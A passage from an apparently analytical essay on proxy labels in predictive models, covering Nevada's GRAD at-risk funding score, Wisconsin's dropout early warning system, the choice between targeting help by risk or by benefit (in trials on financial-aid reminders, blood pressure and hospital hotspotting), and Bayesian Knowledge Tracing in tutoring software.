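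A second poverty measure, direct certification, has become the main alternative to the score. It covers pupils whose families already receive public assistance, such as food benefits or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These pupils qualify for free lunches without applying. Because the measure identifies pupils family by family, it covers only 42 per cent of Nevada's pupils.

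### How Infinite Campus builds its label

Four of the company's employees described the model in a conference paper, *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt et al., 2019). They took past school records and gave each pupil one label for each school year.

| What happened in that year or later | Label for the year |
|---|---|
| The pupil dropped out, repeated a grade, moved down a grade, or left through expulsion or another removal | Needs early warning |
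| None of these happened, and the pupil graduated | Does not need early warning |
| The pupil transferred out of the company's system or was still enrolled | Ignore |

For example, if a pupil dropped out in 2016, the label on their eighth-grade record from 2014 is "needs early warning". If a pupil repeated ninth grade and then graduated, the years up to the failed one get the same label, and the later years get "does not need early warning".

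This label is not exactly the same as failing to graduate on time. A pupil expelled from one school may still graduate on time from another, but will be labelled as needing a warning in the years before the expulsion. The label also depends on schools' decisions. If one district makes pupils repeat a year after failing two courses and another lets them continue, two pupils with the same marks can get different labels. Christie and colleagues removed districts with suspiciously high rates of bad or unknown outcomes. Three people also independently sorted each state's enrolment codes into outcomes and then resolved their disagreements. But the districts had not checked the labels against what had happened to their pupils.

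Leaving out pupils who transferred avoids guessing how their schooling ended, but it creates selective labels. The model learns only from pupils whose outcomes the company knows, then scores everyone, including pupils who are about to move. If moving disrupts pupils' education in ways that earlier records do not show, the model will underestimate their risk. The features do include past changes of address and school, which should help with pupils who move often.

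### What an AUC of 0.941 shows

Christie and colleagues had about 6.4 million labelled student-years from 32 states, of which roughly 16 per cent were labelled "needs early warning". They used about 70 features from the current year and the same ones from the year before, covering grades, attendance, behaviour, stability at home and school, and background such as age. They also added averages for each student's school, district and postcode area, so a student's score can depend on classmates and neighbours. A large collection of decision trees combines these features into a probability, which the company converts to a scale from 50 (high risk) to 150 (low risk).

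On the half of the data kept for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.941, which means it correctly ranked about 94 in 100 pairs of student-years with different labels. A model that used only academic features reached 0.914, so adding attendance, behaviour and stability improved the ranking fairly little.

A model with a high AUC still makes many errors. About 158 of every 1,000 student-years would have the label "needs early warning". If a school picked the 158 with the worst scores, about 114 of them would have the label and 44 would not, and the school would miss another 44 that had it. Nevada selects a fifth of its pupils, or 200 in 1,000. If the label were as common there as in the company's data, even perfect predictions would leave at least 42 of those 200 without it.

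The AUC is probably also lower when Nevada uses the score, because the state counts at-risk pupils on or around 1 October, early in the school year, while Christie and colleagues tested the model on records of complete years. The label includes bad outcomes in the same year, so if a pupil stopped attending in February and then dropped out, the features included the months of absence. This resembles the label leakage in tests of sepsis alerts. To make scores usable in autumn, the company blends the new year's data with the previous year's, but the AUC of 0.941 does not measure how well this works.

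The 2019 model covered only grades 6 to 12, but Nevada also funds younger at-risk children, including some who have just started kindergarten, about 13 years before they could graduate. The model's AUC rose from 0.896 for sixth graders to 0.953 for twelfth graders, who were closest to graduation. Infinite Campus has continued to change the model since 2019, but the published AUCs do not measure its accuracy for five-year-olds.

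Finally, the AUC compares the score with the label, not with need. Suppose a homeless pupil passes every course because a teacher helps for two hours a day. If the pupil graduates, a low predicted risk counts as correct, even though the pupil might have dropped out without that help.

### Fewer pupils and more money for each

The change of definition had a dramatic effect on funding, as the Commission's figures show.

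| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Lunch eligibility | GRAD score |
| Eligible pupils | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Money per pupil | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The payment per pupil rose almost thirteenfold, partly because the state more than tripled the total. If the total had stayed at $60.3 million, dividing it among fewer pupils would have raised the payment only to about $950.

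Sources differ on how many pupils were eligible before. The same presentation gives 271,618 for 2021, without explaining why this differs from the 247,286 for fiscal 2022. Eligibility fell by 77 per cent from the first count, or 74 per cent from the second. Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns on school funding, instead compares today's figure with a projection of almost 70,000 made in 2020, the year the Commission recommended the new model. That comparison makes the fall look much smaller, probably because the projection already assumed the new method.

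The number of pupils counted as at risk fell by three quarters mostly because of the cutoff, not because the algorithm found those pupils not to be at risk. The earlier 271,618 pupils were over half of the state's total, so Nevada had fewer than about 543,000 pupils, and a fifth of them is at most 109,000. Any measure that ranked pupils and counted only a fifth of them as at risk would have produced a similar fall, whatever outcome it predicted.

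Most of the remaining difference comes from a rule that allows schools only one kind of extra funding per pupil. Schools get more for an English learner than for an at-risk pupil, and the state funds special education separately. In the lowest fifth of scores, 21 per cent of pupils were English learners and 20 per cent had a special education plan. If no pupil was in both groups, removing both groups would reduce the 109,000 to about 64,000, close to the actual count. The label determines which pupils are in the lowest fifth but has little effect on their number.

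The label gives no reason to set the share at a fifth. The Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding* links the figure to a common scheme for organising school support, in which ordinary teaching is enough for at least 80 per cent of pupils, 10 to 15 per cent need help in small groups, and 3 to 5 per cent need intensive individual help. The scheme is a reasonable basis for planning, but it is a general rule and not a finding about Nevada, where poverty is widespread. Educate Nevada Now (2024) told the Commission that the aim had been to reduce eligibility. It cited a promotional video in which the company said that customers could adjust the score to the number of pupils they wanted to serve. This means that the customer chooses the number, but it does not explain why Nevada chose a fifth.

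### Why almost half the group changed in a year

The number of at-risk pupils fell by less than 4 per cent between 2022/23 and 2023/24, from 63,047 to 60,793. But Tanner and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the pupils in the 2022/23 group were not in the 2023/24 group.

| Reason | Pupils who left the group | Pupils who joined it |
|---|---|---|
| Their GRAD score changed | 16,984 | 19,055 |
| They left or entered Nevada's public schools | 10,428 | 7,361 |
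| They moved to or from another kind of funding | 1,996 | 738 |
| Total | 29,408 | 27,154 |

Some of this turnover would happen under any measure, because pupils graduate and families move. If the state had used direct certification, 28 per cent would have left the group. Among pupils who stayed in Nevada's public schools and in the same funding category, about a third lost their at-risk status because of their scores.

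A pupil's label changes much less than this. The label "does not need early warning" means the pupil had no bad outcome in that year or later, so every later year must have the same label. A pupil can move from needing a warning to not needing one, for example after repeating a grade, but never the other way. Yet 19,055 pupils joined the at-risk group in a single year because their scores forecast different outcomes, although their eventual outcomes had not changed.

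Even good forecasts would produce some turnover. A forecast should change when a pupil starts skipping school, and because the group is always the lowest fifth, a pupil can enter it just because others have improved. But much of the turnover reflects uncertainty about who will graduate. A school that hires a tutor for its at-risk pupils may lose the money to other schools a year later, even though its pupils need the tutor as much as before.

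The effects differ widely between districts. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and has most of the state's at-risk pupils, lost 49 of its 53,670. Washoe County lost 1,833 of its 5,057, or 36 per cent, which at $3,294 each comes to about $6 million. Roughly half of Washoe's loss came from changed scores. Direct certification would have reduced Washoe's count by less (7 per cent) but Clark's by more (5 per cent).

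### Overlap with other measures of need

Tanner and colleagues found considerable overlap between at-risk pupils and pupils whom other measures identified as in need, and said this gave the algorithm "some face validity". The table combines figures from their report and from WestEd's slides on the same work, *Nevada's At-risk Indicator* (2025).

| Other sign of need | Share of at-risk pupils | Share of all pupils | Share of pupils with this sign who are at risk |
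|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for free or reduced-price lunch | 96% | 82% | 24% |
| Directly certified | 74% | 42% | 36% |
| English learner | 21% | 14% | 29% |
| Special education plan | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| Lowest level in English | 60% | 34% | 39% |
| Lowest level in mathematics | 70% | 41% | 38% |

The 96 per cent overlap with lunch eligibility is only 14 percentage points higher than the 82 per cent that would have resulted if the state had picked pupils at random.

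The score also overlaps with poverty partly because its inputs include lunch eligibility, homelessness and foster care, according to the Commission's presentation. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of convergent validity, because a score will usually correlate with its inputs whether or not they measure need.

Test results are better evidence. Pupils took these tests in spring 2024, about seven months after the state had identified those at risk, so the results could not have influenced the scores used to identify them. The at-risk pupils did much worse than others, which shows that many struggling pupils can be identified with the score. But the score is partly based on earlier grades and test results, so a simple list of pupils with low marks might have worked just as well.

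The last column matters most to the dispute because it shows how many pupils the score leaves out. About 60 per cent of pupils at the lowest level in English and 64 per cent of directly certified pupils were not at risk according to the score. Many of them may well graduate, but a pupil can graduate without having learned to read well, so graduation is a deficient criterion for educational need in general.

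### What "more targeted" means

Tanner and colleagues call the score "more targeted" than traditional measures because it selects some poor pupils or foster children for funding instead of the whole group. They argue that a child who is in foster care and also failing at school is more likely to need help than foster children in general. They make this argument "assuming Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies a student's risk of not graduating", but their report does not test that assumption. A lottery among directly certified pupils would also select fewer pupils than direct certification does, so showing that the score identifies pupils at risk of not graduating would require comparing the scores of Nevada's pupils with their later graduation records.

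Critics would object to the score even if its forecasts were accurate, because many pupils get nothing under it. In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (May 2026), Educate Nevada Now accepts that the score identifies pupils in need but objects to how many others it leaves out. The group describes pupils who look stable but could fall behind after one misfortune, such as a homeless pupil who did not qualify and whose principal had worked hard to keep them on track. It wants the state to use direct certification.

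The two sides partly disagree about what the money is for. If Nevada wants to raise its graduation rate, it makes sense to identify pupils who may not graduate, although those at the highest risk may not benefit most from help. If it wants to make up for the disadvantages of growing up poor, poor pupils with good marks also have a claim to the money. The law's wording, assistance "to graduate", favours the first purpose, but the State Board may also take poverty into account under the law.

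Direct certification misses about a quarter of the pupils whom the score identifies, including some who are failing but whose families receive no assistance. Tanner and colleagues estimate that 143,433 pupils would have qualified through it in 2023/24. Paying $3,294 for each would cost about $470 million, compared with about $200 million for the 60,793 who qualified by their scores. If the state divided the $200 million among the larger group, it could pay only about $1,400 per pupil. Educate Nevada Now estimates that 90,000 to 100,000 directly certified pupils would qualify, which would make the change cheaper.

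### Race, sex and the choices schools make

The score identifies 46 per cent of Black pupils as at risk, compared with 9 per cent of White pupils and 4 per cent of Asian pupils. In the company's national data, 27 per cent of student-years for Black pupils and 13 per cent for White pupils were labelled "needs early warning". Christie and colleagues report almost the same AUC for both groups, 0.940 and 0.937. As with the calibration of the health care algorithm on costs, this comparison cannot reveal label bias, because AUC is calculated by treating the label as correct. If schools are quicker to expel Black pupils for the same behaviour, a model that predicts expulsions well will overestimate how much more academic help these pupils need than others.

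Such a bias would have the opposite effect from the one in health care, bringing more money to schools with many Black pupils. But it would also label some of those pupils as likely failures based on how schools had treated others. Neither the company's paper nor WestEd's report compares pupils who behaved alike, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

Boys are also more likely than girls to count as at risk (24 per cent compared with 17 per cent). This difference led to a discussion of legal and ethical concerns about using sex as an input, according to the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* for November 2025.

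### Schools that already support their pupils well

Educate Nevada Now criticizes the formula for "punishing success". If a school uses its at-risk money to improve a pupil's attendance and grades, the pupil's score rises, and the school loses the money for that pupil once the score passes the cutoff. The Nevada Independent reports a cutoff of 72 on the scale from 50 to 150, so a school loses the whole payment for a pupil whose score rises from 71 to 73, even though the pupil's risk has barely changed.

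The label can cause a similar problem before a school receives any money. Suppose that two schools each have 100 pupils with the same difficulties, and that 30 pupils in each would drop out without extra help. One school pays for tutors out of its ordinary budget, and only ten of its pupils drop out. The other has no tutors, and all 30 drop out. A model trained on these labels, with each school's average grades and attendance as inputs, can learn to give the first school's pupils better scores. The second school then gets more money. If the first school can no longer afford its tutors, its dropouts will rise to 30.

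Whether this is a mistake depends on what "additional services" means in the law. If it means services beyond those pupils already get, the second school's pupils do need more. If it means services beyond ordinary teaching, pupils at both schools have equal needs, and using the label penalises the school that met them. A poverty measure avoids the problem because a family's income does not depend on how well the school teaches.

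The opposite incentive also exists. The features include past expulsions and repeated grades, so a school that often holds pupils back could qualify for more money. Few schools are likely to do this on purpose. The score combines dozens of features, and the cutoff depends on every other pupil in the state, so a school could hardly predict what it would gain.

There is little evidence that schools lose money because their pupils improve. Educate Nevada Now points to the nearly 17,000 pupils who lost their status because of their scores, but nobody has established how many had improved because of extra help. Others may have improved without it or been close to the cutoff all along. The teachers and principals the group quotes were complaining about an earlier state grant, which also stopped when results improved.

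Tanner and colleagues examined one form of support, the help that schools receive when the state gives them its lowest rating of one star. They compared schools just below the threshold for a second star with schools just above it, since these should otherwise be alike. In Clark County, the one-star rating raised mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations among all pupils and by 0.20 among at-risk pupils. In English, the gains were 0.29 and 0.08, though the 0.08 gain could easily be due to chance. The help that comes with the rating is separate from at-risk funding, so we cannot judge from these results whether the at-risk money works. But there is no sign in them that the pupils with the lowest GRAD scores gain the most from help.

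### The position in 2026

In March 2024, the Commission voted to remove the fixed fifth from the law and let the State Board set the number of at-risk pupils every two years. As of April 2026, the law had not changed. The Board can replace the score without new legislation, but under a 2025 funding law, no new measure could take effect before the 2026–27 school year (Nevada Department of Education, *2025 Session Board Impacts*, 2025).

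A subcommittee of the Board spent part of 2025 looking for a replacement. In August, it considered models that combined direct certification with low test results, according to the minutes of the Nevada State Board of Education's *“At-Risk” Subcommittee Meeting* (2025). Members wanted a more stable and transparent measure, but kindergarten and some high school grades lacked usable test results. They also discussed automatically including all homeless and foster children. By October, the chair favoured counting directly certified pupils who were below grade level, according to the Board's minutes of a later *“At-Risk” Subcommittee Meeting* (2025). The state's lawyer saw no legal obstacle to this.

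Such a rule would be much easier to explain than a score with 70 features. It would also change the target from future graduation to present achievement among poor pupils. But a school would still lose money when a pupil reached grade level.

In November 2025, the Commission asked for ways to smooth yearly swings in funding, and for work on a simpler index that would be as accurate as the GRAD score. Smoothing would give schools time to adjust without changing which pupils count as needing help. If the index's designers judge its accuracy by how well it reproduces the GRAD score, it will inherit the weaknesses of on-time graduation as a measure of need.

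Nevada still used the score in May 2026, when Educate Nevada Now reported that Clark County's schools had lost $36 million in at-risk funding over the past school year. That month, the Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed removing the fixed fifth as one of four possible topics for the one bill the Commission may propose for a regular legislative session. It also recorded a February motion to let each pupil bring in more than one kind of extra funding, except for special education, if the state provides more money. The Commission had a draft of its bill request in June. In November, state and district officials were proposing changes to the formula that could make funding more stable for districts with falling enrolment, according to *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026).

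## Dropout risk as a guide to which students will benefit from help

Schools with an early warning system usually try to help the students with the highest predicted risk of dropping out, and Nevada uses its GRAD score to direct money in the same way. This makes sense if the students at highest risk also gain the most from help. But a model trained on graduation records estimates how likely students are to graduate, not how much a tutor or counsellor would change that likelihood.

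### Risk and benefit

Let Y(0) be 1 if a student would graduate without extra help and 0 if not, and let Y(1) be the same for the student's outcome with help. For students with features X,

risk = 1 − P(Y(0) = 1 | X)

benefit = P(Y(1) = 1 | X) − P(Y(0) = 1 | X)

Liu and colleagues contrast policies that help people whose risk exceeds a threshold with those that help people whose expected benefit does. If places are limited, choosing the students who would benefit most produces the most graduates. A student's risk of dropping out only sets an upper limit on that benefit. Help can raise the chance of graduating by at most 5 percentage points for a student with a 5 per cent risk, while a student with a 70 per cent risk could gain as many as 70 points or none.

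Suppose a school can offer mathematics tutoring to 100 students and has three groups of that size.

| Group of 100 students | Graduate without tutoring | Graduate with tutoring | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at night and rarely attend | 30 | 33 | 70% | 3 points |
| Attend, but are failing mathematics | 65 | 80 | 35% | 15 points |
| Pass all their courses | 95 | 96 | 5% | 1 point |

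The school gets 15 more graduates if it ranks students by benefit and tutors those who are failing mathematics, but only three more if it ranks them by risk and tutors those who work at night. A more accurate risk model would not help, because the risks in the table are already exact. The students who work at night may well need help the most, but mathematics tutoring can't do much about the difficulties their jobs cause.

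The benefit of help is harder to estimate than the risk of dropping out. School records can show how a student did with a tutor or without one, but not both, so they cannot contain the benefit as a label. Researchers can estimate it for groups by offering help at random and comparing the outcomes of similar students who did and did not get the offer.

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

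Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, in 2012. It predicts whether middle school students will graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and race. High school counsellors mainly use the predictions to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The department recommends starting with the students labelled high risk, about 11 per cent of the total, but each school decides what help to give.

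*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders with known graduation outcomes. The system ranked these students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk students.

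The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the high-risk label helped students graduate. DEWS adds a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to a student's predicted probability of graduating, and labels the student high risk if the result is below 0.785. Two students with results of 0.784 and 0.786 are practically alike, but only the first gets the label. The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

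The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label. This estimate is based on 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points. The moderate-risk label raised the rate by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all.

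These estimates apply only to students near the cutoffs, so they don't show whether students with the worst scores gained more or less than others. They also measure the effect of a label, which does little for a student if the school has no help to offer or doesn't know how to use the prediction. One superintendent told reporters that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out'".

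Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial that randomly assigned 73 schools to adopt an early warning system or not. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advising and the data together.

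### False alarms and race

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that DEWS is wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicts that a student will not graduate on time. But the high-risk label means that the student's predicted chance of graduating is below 78.5 per cent, not that the student will probably drop out. Even if every estimate were perfect, most of the labelled students could still graduate. Students who graduate because they were labelled and then given help also count as false alarms, though help that raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points would explain only a few of the false alarms.

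The Markup also found that the system was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. This seems to conflict with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that the scores were too pessimistic for everyone, especially for White students. Among students with an actual 80 per cent chance of graduating, White students had a score of around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach these White students first, although both groups were at equal risk.

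Both findings can be true because false alarms can be counted as a share of the students labelled high risk or as a share of the students who graduate. Suppose that 940 of 1,000 White students graduate, including 40 of the 50 whom the system labels high risk. Suppose also that 750 of 1,000 Black students graduate, including 195 of the 300 labelled high risk. The label is then wrong for 80 per cent of the White students who get it and 65 per cent of the Black students. But only 4 per cent of White graduates had the label, compared with 26 per cent of Black graduates. Students told The Markup that the labels were stigmatising and discouraging, and in this example 195 Black students who went on to graduate would have had one, compared with 40 White students.

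Abigail Swetz, a spokesperson for the department, denied that the analysis was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". She said the state needed such tools because of racism in the education system. When The Markup sent its findings, she replied that its reporters fundamentally misunderstood the system, but did not explain how.

In September 2023, the department said it was studying its early warning systems and considering changes, according to García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*. By then, civil rights lawyers had also objected that US law allows the government to use race only in a way that is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts may be such an interest, but the state can hardly use it to justify the labels if they do not prevent any dropouts.

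### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They then used each model to score a test group of about 40,000 students and selected the 11 per cent with the worst scores.

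| Students picked by | Graduated on time | Attendance | Test scores, standard deviations below average | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 61% | 88% | 1.1 | 63% |
| School and district features only | 68% | 91% | 0.7 | 52.5% |

The individual model was better at finding future dropouts. But the researchers argue that this makes no difference if help raises the chance of graduating by the same amount for every student who is not already almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11 per cent is about 7,150. If help raised each of these students' chances by 5 percentage points, using either model to choose them would lead to about 360 more graduates.

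The assumption of equal gains is hard to check. The researchers found no clear differences in the label's effect between groups of students, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule them out. They suggest that students picked based on their school may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating. If students who are further behind gain more, the individual model would be the better choice.

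A model based only on schools overlooks students who struggle in good schools. About 10 per cent of the test group were not picked by school, although the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90 per cent. Even so, a school-based model suits a state where dropouts are highly concentrated, and five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which individual predictions do better than school or neighbourhood averages only if the schools or neighbourhoods differ little from one another and there is enough money to help many people.

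Wisconsin had considered giving money directly to struggling districts before it built DEWS. According to The Markup, the department asked for $20 million for this in 2011, but the governor cut it from the budget. The department began piloting DEWS the next year.

### Reminders to renew student aid

A large experiment at the City University of New York shows how poorly a ranking by risk can identify the students who will benefit from help. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the deadline. In 2017 and 2018, the university and the behavioural design group ideas42 sent emails and text messages to randomly chosen community college students who had not yet renewed. The other students got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent in the first year and from 38 to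 50 per cent in the second.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used these data to ask which students a college should remind if it could remind only half. They estimated each student's benefit with a causal forest, a method that repeatedly divides people into groups so that the effect of treatment differs as much as possible between them. They also predicted how likely each student was to apply without a reminder. They then tested different rules for choosing whom to remind, using students whose data had not been used to build the rules. The table gives the results for 22,192 students from 2017.

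| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| Those with the largest benefit according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest benefit according to a simple formula based on their chance of applying | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students at highest risk of missing the deadline was worse than sending them to students chosen at random. Many of the high-risk students had probably left college, and the reminders had a smaller effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

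The formula in the last row assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. (The odds are the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying.) If that number is 1.3, a reminder raises a 50 per cent chance of applying to 56.5 per cent, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. A student who starts at 5 per cent gains only 1.4 points, and one who starts at 95 per cent gains 1.1. The formula therefore favours students whose chance of applying is near 50 per cent.

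A text message can prompt someone who already meant to apply, but it does little for someone who has given up on college or cannot fill in the form. An adviser who sat down with each student might help the highest-risk students much more, so the result needs testing before a college applies it to tutoring or counselling. Reminders are also so cheap that the college could send them to everyone.

### Blood pressure treatment

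Doctors often assume that patients at the highest risk gain the most from treatment. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, tested this assumption using two trials with 10,672 participants. The trials had randomly assigned people to a systolic blood pressure target of below 120 or below 140 mmHg. The researchers used a causal forest to estimate how much the lower target would reduce each person's chance of cardiovascular problems, such as a heart attack or stroke, within three years.

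They then compared two rules for deciding who gets the lower target. Giving it to everyone whose systolic pressure was at least 130 reduced the risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Giving it to everyone with a positive estimated benefit reduced the risk by 9.36 points. Doctors would therefore have to treat about 61 people to prevent one case under the first rule, compared with about 11 under the second. Inoue (2025) adds in *The High-benefit Approach* that the results were similar when the researchers measured risk with a cardiovascular risk score instead of blood pressure.

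However, the figure of 9.36 points is hard to believe. Across both trials, 9.3 per cent of people with the higher target had one of these problems, compared with 7.7 per cent of people with the lower target, a difference of 1.6 points. About 80 per cent of the participants had a positive estimated benefit. If the lower target had reduced their risk by 9.36 points, it would have had to raise the risk of the remaining fifth by about 30 points to leave an overall difference of 1.6. Such severe harm is very unlikely, so the advantage of choosing by benefit is probably much smaller than reported. The researchers say that future research needs to validate their findings.

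### The Camden hotspotting trial

In Camden, New Jersey, a group of health care providers called the Camden Coalition became nationally known for "hotspotting", using hospital data to find the patients who are admitted most often and giving them intensive help. The people eligible for its programme made up less than 0.5 per cent of the city's population but accounted for 11 per cent of the city's hospital spending. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients at home after discharge, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

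Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. All had at least two chronic conditions, other difficulties such as homelessness, drug use or a lack of social support, and at least one hospital stay in the six months before the admission during which they joined the trial. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3 per cent of the programme's patients were readmitted, compared with 61.7 per cent of those receiving usual care. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the readmission rate was 0.82 percentage points higher in the programme group (95 per cent confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61).

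Without a control group, the programme would have looked like a great success, because its patients' admission rate fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before they joined and the six months after. But the rate fell by a similar amount among patients who received usual care. People who have just been in hospital repeatedly are often at an unusually bad point in their lives, and many improve without special help. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make almost any programme for high-risk people seem to work.

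The trial shows that high risk does not guarantee benefit, but it did not test whether other patients would have gained more. Finkelstein and colleagues note that similar programmes substantially reduced readmissions in several earlier trials, whose patients had less complex problems and used hospitals less. The Camden Coalition made the same point in its response and added that the trial was too small to detect effects on particular groups of patients. The programme also often missed its own goals. Only 28 per cent of patients got both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven.

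*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of choosing patients among 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. At first, all the clinics ranked patients by predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. In September 2024, some clinics began to rank them by how much care management was predicted to reduce that risk. Only about a fifth of the patients in the top third of one ranking were also in the top third of the other. The patients with the largest predicted benefit tended to have newer illnesses and more practical problems, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug. Training the care management algorithm to predict illness instead of cost would not necessarily have identified these patients, because patients who are ill are not always likely to respond to help.

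The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than expected, a fall of about half. This effect is surprisingly large, since staff worked with only 31 per cent of the patients. Those patients had 208.4 fewer per 1,000 per month, which accounts for only about 64 of the 92.4 if they were enrolled for as long as the others. The rest of the fall would have to come from patients the programme never reached. Some other difference between the clinics may therefore have contributed, especially as the researchers did not choose at random which clinics would switch. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provided the care and may profit from the algorithm.

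### When the people at highest risk should come first

Even if we knew exactly how much each person would benefit, we might not want to choose whom to help on that basis. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to put the neediest or most vulnerable people first, but want institutions to state and discuss this aim openly. In the tutoring example, putting the neediest first would mean three more graduates among the students who work at night instead of 15 among those failing mathematics. To justify this, the school would have to value each extra graduate who works at night at least five times as much as one from the group failing mathematics. Some people would accept this because they think a fair school should do the most for students with the worst chances.

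Fairness is a weaker reason to give people help when that help does not work for them. Inoue argues that doctors should look for other treatments for high-risk patients who benefit little from a treatment, because this group often includes people who are poor or have little education. The students who work at night might likewise gain more from a grant that let them work fewer hours than from tutoring.

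Urgency can also be a reason to help high-risk students first. If one student is likely to leave school this month and another may leave in two years, the school can help the first now and still have time to help the second. A risk score can identify urgent cases, but the reason to help these students first is that they lose more by waiting. Giving help sooner has no advantage if the available help would not keep the student in school.

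Risk is also more practical to use because developers can estimate it from ordinary records. Few schools could run an experiment with more than 20,000 students, and even with that many, Athey and colleagues found that their causal forest gave noisy estimates of benefit. The simple formula did better because it started from a much easier prediction of who would apply anyway. A school could use dropout risk in the same way, but it would first need an experiment to learn whether its help works best for students at high, medium or low risk.

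## Correct answers during practice as a measure of learning

Tutoring software has to decide every few minutes whether a student should keep practising a skill or move on. This decision should depend on what the student knows and will still be able to do later without help. The software cannot observe this, but it records every answer, so developers use correct answers during practice as a proxy for knowledge.

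### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced the best-known method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), in the mid-1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. After every answer, the software uses four numbers for each skill to update P(L), its estimate of the probability that the student knows the skill.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(L₀), initial knowledge | Chance that the student knows the skill before practising it |
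| P(T), learning | Chance that a student who does not know the skill learns it from one question |
| P(S), slip | Chance of a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill |
| P(G), guess | Chance of a correct answer from a student who does not |

*Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) sets out the update in two steps. The first revises the estimate in the light of the answer:

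P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − P(S)) / [P(L)(1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L))P(G)]

P(L | wrong) = P(L)P(S) / [P(L)P(S) + (1 − P(L))(1 − P(G))]

The second allows for learning from the question itself:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))P(T)

Suppose the probability of initial knowledge is 0.4, of learning 0.2, of a slip 0.1 and of a correct guess 0.2, and a student gets the first question right. Either the student knew the skill and did not slip (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or did not know it and guessed correctly (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). The probability that the student knew it is therefore 0.36/0.48, or 0.75, and the learning step raises this to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. A wrong answer would have reduced the estimate to 0.08, and the learning step would have raised it to 0.26. A second correct answer raises the estimate from 0.80 to 0.96. Many systems let students move on at 0.95, so this student would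 finish the skill after two questions.

*pyBKT* (2021), a software library, estimates the learning, guess and slip values from past students' answers, without data on which students knew the skill. The label in BKT is therefore also whether an answer was correct, and BKT's estimate of knowledge depends on its assumptions about how knowledge relates to answers.

The equations also have no term for forgetting, so the estimate is still 0.96 when the student returns after the summer holidays. *StanBKT* (2026) includes a forgetting rate, but forgetting can show up in practice records only if students return to old skills.

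### Models that predict the next answer

Since 2015, many researchers have used neural networks, beginning with Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT). DKT uses a student's whole history of answers to predict whether the next one will be correct, without separately estimating what the student knows. Researchers train such models to predict the next answer and rank them by how well they do so. *MBP-KT* (2026), for example, uses AUC on the next answer as its main measure. In *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019), Scruggs, Baker and McLaren knew of no paper among the dozens on DKT and its successors that had compared a model's estimates with a test outside the software.

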